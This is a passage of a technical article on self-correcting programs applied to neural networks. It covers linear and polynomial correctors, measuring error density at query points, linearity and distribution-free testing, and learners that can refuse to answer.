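Training on random problems removes the bias toward common numbers, but the model must still learn the operation. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) found that small transformers learned better when the training data showed intermediate steps or had the answer's digits in reverse order, but they still did not learn the operations in full generality.

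These results no longer describe the strongest models, which are far more capable and can write a short program to do the multiplication. When a program does the arithmetic, the frequency of the numbers doesn't matter. For a model that answers directly, a developer can find the relevant error density by generating random problems and checking the answers.

### How little accuracy linear problems need

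In a linear problem, the task is to multiply a vector x by a fixed n × n matrix M over a finite field. The linear corrector's 75% requirement also applies here, since less accurate answers can fit two different linear functions equally well.

A corrector that can also read the entries of M can tell such functions apart. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022), by Asadi, Golovnev, Gur and Shinkar, introduced a method for programs that are right on only a small share ε of inputs. Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu explain the method in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026).

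Even if the inputs that the program gets right have no visible pattern, the vectors we can get by adding t of them and subtracting t others, for a suitable t of order log(1/ε), include every vector in some large subspace V, by the Bogolyubov–Ruzsa lemma, a theorem about sums of sets. To find Mv for a vector v in V, the corrector writes v as a random combination of 2t points, with t points added and t subtracted, runs the program on each point, and combines the answers. The answers are all right with probability at least ε²ᵗ⁺¹.

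This is usually much too small for a majority vote. The corrector instead repeats the procedure until its list of candidates very probably contains Mv, and then compares the candidates in pairs. When two candidates differ in some coordinate, the corrector computes that coordinate of Mv from the corresponding row of M and discards any candidate that has it wrong. Computing one coordinate takes about n steps, compared with n² for the whole product.

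The number of repetitions grows quickly as accuracy falls. Even with t = 2, the guaranteed success probability is 1 in 32 for a program that is right half the time and 1 in 100,000 for one that is right 10% of the time. For vectors outside V, the corrector must first find a few vectors that extend V and compute their products with M.

Asadi and colleagues give a quantum algorithm, suggested by ChatGPT 5.5, that does all this in about n^(4/3) steps if ε is fixed and the program takes about n steps. The previous record was about n^(3/2). For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the new algorithm takes 10⁸ steps, the previous one 10⁹, and direct multiplication 10¹². Hirahara and Shimizu showed that on ordinary computers, over small fields, no reduction can beat n² steps without some advance information about the matrix and the program.

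The quantum algorithm has to run the program on superpositions of inputs, so it can't use a neural network on classical hardware. But Asadi and colleagues also describe a classical algorithm for programs that either give the right answer or decline to answer. If such a program answers a fixed share of inputs, this algorithm takes only slightly longer than the program, ignoring constants. A network that answered 10% of inputs and declined the rest would qualify only if all its answers were correct.

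### Why use a network at all

If we can compute correct answers at random inputs on demand, we don't need a network, because we could apply the reduction to our own method and obtain f(x). For multiplication modulo 113, we don't even need the reduction, since a computer can do the multiplication directly.

A network can still help if correct answers take a long time to compute. Suppose computing an exact answer takes an hour and running the network takes a second. Labeling 10,000 training examples takes 10,000 hours. A corrector that runs the network 44 times then takes less than a minute per input, so it makes up the labeling time after a little over 10,000 inputs. If each run took two minutes, 44 runs would take longer than the exact calculation, and the network would never save time.

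Labels may also be available only for a fixed set of inputs. An attacker on learning with errors has random rows with noisy labels and can't request a label for any other row. The most informative input would be the vector (1, 0, …, 0), whose noise-free label is the first entry of the secret, but this vector will practically never be among the random rows. If a network has learned to give the noise-free answer on more than 75% of uniform rows, however, the linear corrector can recover the first entry using only uniform queries to the network. It can recover every other entry in the same way.

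For some functions, such as the discrete logarithm, we can label random inputs with little computation by choosing the answer first. We pick a random exponent, say 10, and compute 3¹⁰ = 63 modulo 113, which gives us the input 63 with the label 10. Finding the exponent from 63 alone requires a search, which becomes infeasible for suitably chosen primes with hundreds of digits.

The discrete logarithm also has a random self-reduction with a single query. The corrector multiplies x by 3ʳ for a random r, queries the network for the logarithm of the result, and subtracts r. It can check the answer by raising 3 to that power, so it doesn't need a vote and can try again with a new r after a wrong answer. A network that was right on 1% of uniform inputs would yield the logarithm of any x after about 100 queries on average. Much of today's cryptography relies on the assumption that no efficient program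 for ordinary computers can compute discrete logarithms for large primes. If that is true, no network of practical size can learn the function well enough to be useful, even with unlimited training data from the right distribution.

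## Measuring the error density at the query points

If a network trains on uniformly random inputs, its test accuracy measures how often it is right at the query points. For any other network, developers have to measure this separately, and the method depends on whether they can get correct answers for those points.

### With trusted answers

Suppose a slow but reliable program computes f. The developer draws query points in the same way as the reduction, runs the network and the reliable program on each, and counts the disagreements. If the network is wrong on a share e of N independent query points, and its true error density is ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

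P(|e − ε| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and t to 0.02 gives N = ln(40)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 4,600. With that many query points, the measured error density is within 2 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, whether the inputs are images or pairs of numbers. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many query points.

Often the developer only needs to know that the error density is below the corrector's limit, which can take far fewer answers. A network with an error density of 25% or more gets 11 query points in a row right with probability at most 0.75¹¹, or about 4%, so 11 correct answers in a row are enough for the linear corrector. For the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix, which takes 11 queries, the limit is 1/22, and the developer needs 65 correct answers in a row. If computing the correct answer for one query point takes an hour, 11 points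 take about half a day and 4,600 take more than six months.

### The linearity test

Without a trusted program, the developer can still check the network's answers against each other. Let h(x) be the network's answer at x. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's paper on self-correction also contains a test for linear functions, which draws x and y uniformly at random and rejects unless

h(x) + h(y) = h(x + y).

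A linear function always passes the test. The rejection rate is the probability that a random pair fails, and 4,600 pairs are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points without labels. According to Trevisan, users were meant to discard a program that failed the test and run the self-corrector on one that passed.

For functions from n bits to one bit, the linear functions are the parities, and the rejection rate is at least the distance from h to the nearest parity, meaning the share of inputs on which the two differ. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) gives a short proof by Bellare and colleagues.

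Write the bits as 1 and −1, so that adding bits becomes multiplying them. The product h(x)h(y)h(x + y) is then 1 if the test accepts and −1 if it rejects, so its average is 1 − 2r, where r is the rejection rate. The Fourier expansion writes h as a weighted sum of parities. If we substitute it into the product and average over x and y, everything cancels except the cubes of the weights:

1 − 2r = sum of the cubed weights.

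The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest weight. Each weight equals the share of inputs on which h agrees with the corresponding parity minus the share on which it differs. The largest weight is therefore 1 − 2d, where d is the distance to the nearest parity. Since the sum of the cubes is 1 − 2r, we have 1 − 2r ≤ 1 − 2d, so r is at least d.

The majority of three bits has weights 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, whose cubes sum to 0.25, so the test rejects it 37.5% of the time. The nearest parities are the single bits, each of which differs from the majority on 25% of inputs.

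The rejection rate also can't exceed 3d, because a pair can fail only if h differs from the nearest parity at x, y or x + y. So a rejection rate of 6% puts the distance d between 2% and 6%, well within what the linear corrector tolerates.

In other groups, the rejection rate can be lower than the distance. Let h round each number modulo 9 to the nearest multiple of 3, so that 4 becomes 3 and 8 becomes 0. The test fails only when x and y both leave remainder 1 or both leave remainder 2 on division by 3, which happens 22% of the time. But every function of the form ax modulo 9 differs from h on at least two thirds of the inputs. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, the rejection rate is still at least a constant times the distance in the settings that researchers have studied.

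A similar test exists for polynomials. The three-query interpolation formula for products modulo 101 becomes a test for degree 2 if we also draw x at random and check whether the network's answers at x and the three query points satisfy the formula.

### Networks that pass and are still wrong

The linearity test shows that a network is close to some linear function, which may not be f. A network that returns 0 at every random point always passes, because the zero function is linear. A network could easily behave this way, since predictions often drift toward a constant on unfamiliar inputs. The test detects any nonzero constant c, because c + c does not equal c.

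The earlier program for 7x was right on the digits and returned 0 on everything else. If the modulus is changed to 10,007, a pair can fail only if x, y or x + y is a nonzero digit, so the rejection rate is below 0.3% even though the program is wrong on 99.9% of all inputs.

An ordinary linearity test measures a function's distance from linearity under the uniform distribution. *Distribution-free testing* remedies this by measuring it under an unknown distribution that the tester can sample, such as the distribution of natural inputs. Halevy and Kushilevitz studied this setting in *Distribution-Free Property Testing* (2003). According to *An Optimal Tester for k-Linear* (2020), they used a self-corrector to turn uniform tests into distribution-free ones. For linear functions, the number of queries is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the distance the test must detect.

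The tester first runs the linearity test at random points. If the network passes, it is close to some linear function g, and the self-corrector can compute g at any input. The tester then draws natural inputs and compares g with the network's answers. In our setting, the developer can compare g with the correct labels instead. In the example modulo 10,007, the corrected value at 3 is 0 but the label is 21, so one labeled input is enough to reveal the problem.

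If g matches the labels on 300 random natural inputs, it is wrong on at most 1% of natural inputs, with 95% confidence. Comparing g with a network of known accuracy is also useful, because it needs no new labels. If the network is right on 99% of natural inputs, and g agrees with it on 99% of them, then g is right on at least 98%.

These checks can succeed where the bounds based on overlapping distributions fail. In the earlier example of 784 independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.4, 99.8% accuracy on natural inputs was compatible with 99.8% error on the queries. Suppose we know that f is a parity. Any two different parities disagree on at least 40% of these natural inputs, so a wrong g matches six labels in a row with probability at most 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If all six match, we can conclude with 95% confidence that g is f. The network's error density at the query points is then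 at most its rejection rate in the linearity test.

### When natural inputs can't separate two functions

The argument for the biased bits works because different parities disagree on many natural inputs. It fails if the natural inputs lie in a subspace on which two linear functions agree. In an earlier example, the correct function was x₁x₂x₃, x₁ was 1 in every natural input, and the model learned x₂x₃. This model passes every linearity test, and its corrected values match every natural label, but it is wrong on half of the queries.

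This does no harm on natural inputs if x₁ is always 1 there, but it does if x₁ is occasionally −1. If x₁ is −1 in one natural input in 1,000, a sample of 300 labeled inputs has a 74% chance of containing no such input. The developer would then accept the corrected function, although it is wrong on all of these rare inputs.

Polynomials have the same weakness. Suppose a network computes the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix modulo 101 and then adds a² − a, where a is the top left entry. The result is still a polynomial of degree 10, so the network passes a test for that degree. On matrices of zeros and ones, a² − a is zero, so the network and the corrector both match every natural label. On random matrices, the network is wrong whenever a is not 0 or 1, which happens 98% of the time. The earlier network that added 1 whenever some entry exceeded 1 would also pass the degree test, but its corrected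 value would be wrong on the first labeled matrix.

For linear functions, the developer can rule out this problem by checking labeled inputs that span the space, but if those labels are noise-free, they already determine f and the network is unnecessary. The check is more useful with noisy labels. If 10% of the labels for uniformly random inputs are wrong, the right parity matches 90% of them and every other parity matches about half. A few dozen examples can therefore confirm a parity that would be very hard to find from such examples alone.

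### Functions of real numbers

*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (Fleming and Yoshida, 2019) extends distribution-free testing to functions of real numbers. The test draws Gaussian points and checks identities such as h(−x) = −h(x) and h(x − y) = h(x) − h(y). If h passes, the test corrects it at natural inputs and compares the result with h. The test makes on the order of (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, regardless of the number of coordinates n.

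The logarithm comes from repeating each correction until it is almost certainly right. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* removed the logarithm by showing that the test can tolerate failed corrections, because one genuine disagreement between h and its corrected version is enough for the test to reject.

These identities show only that h is additive, meaning that h(x + y) = h(x) + h(y). Some very irregular functions of real numbers are additive but not linear, so Fleming and Yoshida assume that h is continuous. Networks with the usual activation functions are continuous.

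The test needs few queries because it can choose related points such as x, y and x − y. Fleming and Yoshida prove that a test restricted to independently sampled points needs a number of samples proportional to n. With fewer than n samples in general position, any set of answers fits some linear function, so the test can't detect that h is nonlinear.

Exact equality is too strict for a network, whose outputs always contain small errors. If h(x) = f(x) + 0.000001 for a linear f, then h fails the test h(x) + h(y) = h(x + y) for every pair. It also differs from f at every point, so its distance from f is 100% by the usual measure.

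In *Testing Sparse Functions over the Reals*, Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) instead measure distance by the average size of the error at Gaussian points, which is 0.000001 in this example. They must also assume that h is bounded within a large ball. Without this assumption, h could be off by 10¹² on one input in a billion. Its average error would then be 1,000, but a test with 10,000 random queries would miss the faulty inputs 99.999% of the time.

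Their tests check for narrower classes of functions, which helps when the developer knows more about f than that it is linear. One test checks whether h is close to a linear function of at most k of its n inputs. It needs roughly k log k + 1/ε queries, but each answer must be accurate to 1/(nk)² of the smallest nonzero coefficient, up to a constant factor. For polynomials with at most k terms, the required accuracy is 1 part in 2^(2ⁿ). With only ten inputs, that is about 1 part in 10³⁰⁸, far finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can provide.

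*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* includes an approximate test for additive functions that works when the natural distribution is unknown. The test always accepts if h is within α of an additive function at every point. It therefore allows the two sides of h(x − y) = h(x) − h(y) to differ by up to 3α, since each of the three values can be off by α. It probably rejects if every additive function differs from h by more than about 21,000 × R × n^1.5 × α on more than a share ε of natural inputs, where R is the radius of a ball that contains nearly all natural inputs.

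For 100 coordinates and inputs in the unit ball, this factor is about 21 million. With α = 10⁻⁷, the relative precision of 32-bit arithmetic, the test is guaranteed to detect only errors larger than about 2. Part of the loss comes from the corrector's shrinking step, which here uses a ball of radius 1/50. The factor n^1.5 comes from a general theorem about nearly additive functions. The test may perform much better than this worst case, but the proof doesn't establish this.

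### Learners that can refuse

The tests so far require f to be linear or a polynomial. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) covers other classes of functions by letting the learner refuse to answer. The learner can refuse when labeled natural inputs and unlabeled queries aren't enough to learn f on the queries, as in the earlier example with odd- and even-numbered points.

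Their learner receives labeled examples from the natural distribution and unlabeled examples from a second distribution, which here would be the query distribution. It either rejects or outputs a classifier, and with high probability any classifier it outputs must have error at most ε under the second distribution. To prevent the learner from always rejecting, the definition also requires it to accept, with high probability, when the two distributions are equal.

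One method compares *moments*, the averages of products of up to k coordinates. The learner rejects if these averages differ too much between the query points and the natural distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the labeled examples and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if the two are close on natural inputs and enough moments match, they are also close on the queries. This gives a guarantee for any function that fits tightly between two low-degree polynomials.

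The comparison ignores differences that don't matter for such functions. Suppose natural inputs are uniform strings of ±1 bits, and the queries are uniform except that x₁x₂x₃ is always 1. Half of the natural strings never occur among the queries, but each bit and each pair of bits has the same distribution as in the natural inputs. A check with k = 2 therefore finds no difference, and the difference doesn't matter for a function such as "x₁ and x₂ are both 1", which is a polynomial of degree 2.

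Another method is useful for *halfspaces*, functions that give one label on each side of a flat boundary. The learner estimates the boundary precisely and finds the region where the remaining uncertainty could change the label. It accepts if few query points fall in that region. Suppose the boundary passes through the origin, the natural inputs are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the queries are Gaussian with standard deviation 400. The label depends only on the direction from the origin, and directions are uniformly distributed in both cases, so the check passes even though the two distributions barely overlap in high dimensions.

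The table gives the main results for inputs with d coordinates.

| Functions | Natural distribution | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Gaussian and similar distributions | polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, without label noise | Gaussian | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform bits | about d^O(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

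Klivans and colleagues also give an algorithm for logical formulas of small size and depth. But some functions are much harder to learn in this model than in the ordinary one. One example is monotone functions of d bits, where changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Ordinary learning takes about 2^√d steps for a fixed error, but Klivans and colleagues prove that a learner that can reject needs 2 to a power proportional to d. Ignoring constants, for d = 100 the ordinary learner needs about a thousand steps and the learner that can reject needs about 10³⁰. The same gap exists for convex sets under the Gaussian distribution.

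These results help self-correctors only a little. The learner is only required to accept when the two distributions are equal, and in that case test accuracy already applies to the queries. With digit scans and uniform noise, even the average pixel value would differ, so the moment check would reject. The linear corrector also relies on an identity that halfspaces don't satisfy. Parities of a few bits satisfy it and are small decision trees, but the result for decision trees assumes that natural inputs are uniformly distributed, as the corrector's queries already are.

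When such a learner accepts, its classifier can help a developer measure an existing network's error density at the query points without labels for those points. If the classifier's error on the queries is at most 1%, and the network disagrees with it on 3% of them, the network's error density there is at most 4%.

A related model, *PQ learning*, lets the learner decline individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole distribution. This would suit a self-corrector, because a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one. Suppose a learner declines 20% of query points and errs on 1%. Then for every x, at least 60% of the linear corrector's trials receive both answers, and at most 2% contain an error. At most about 3% of the completed trials are wrong, so a majority vote still works.

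However, the known general methods for PQ learning rely on learners that work under every distribution. According to Klivans and colleagues, researchers believe such learners need more than polynomial time even for simple conjunctions of bits. A PQ learner may also decline nearly all inputs unlike its training data, leaving the corrector with no completed trials to vote on.
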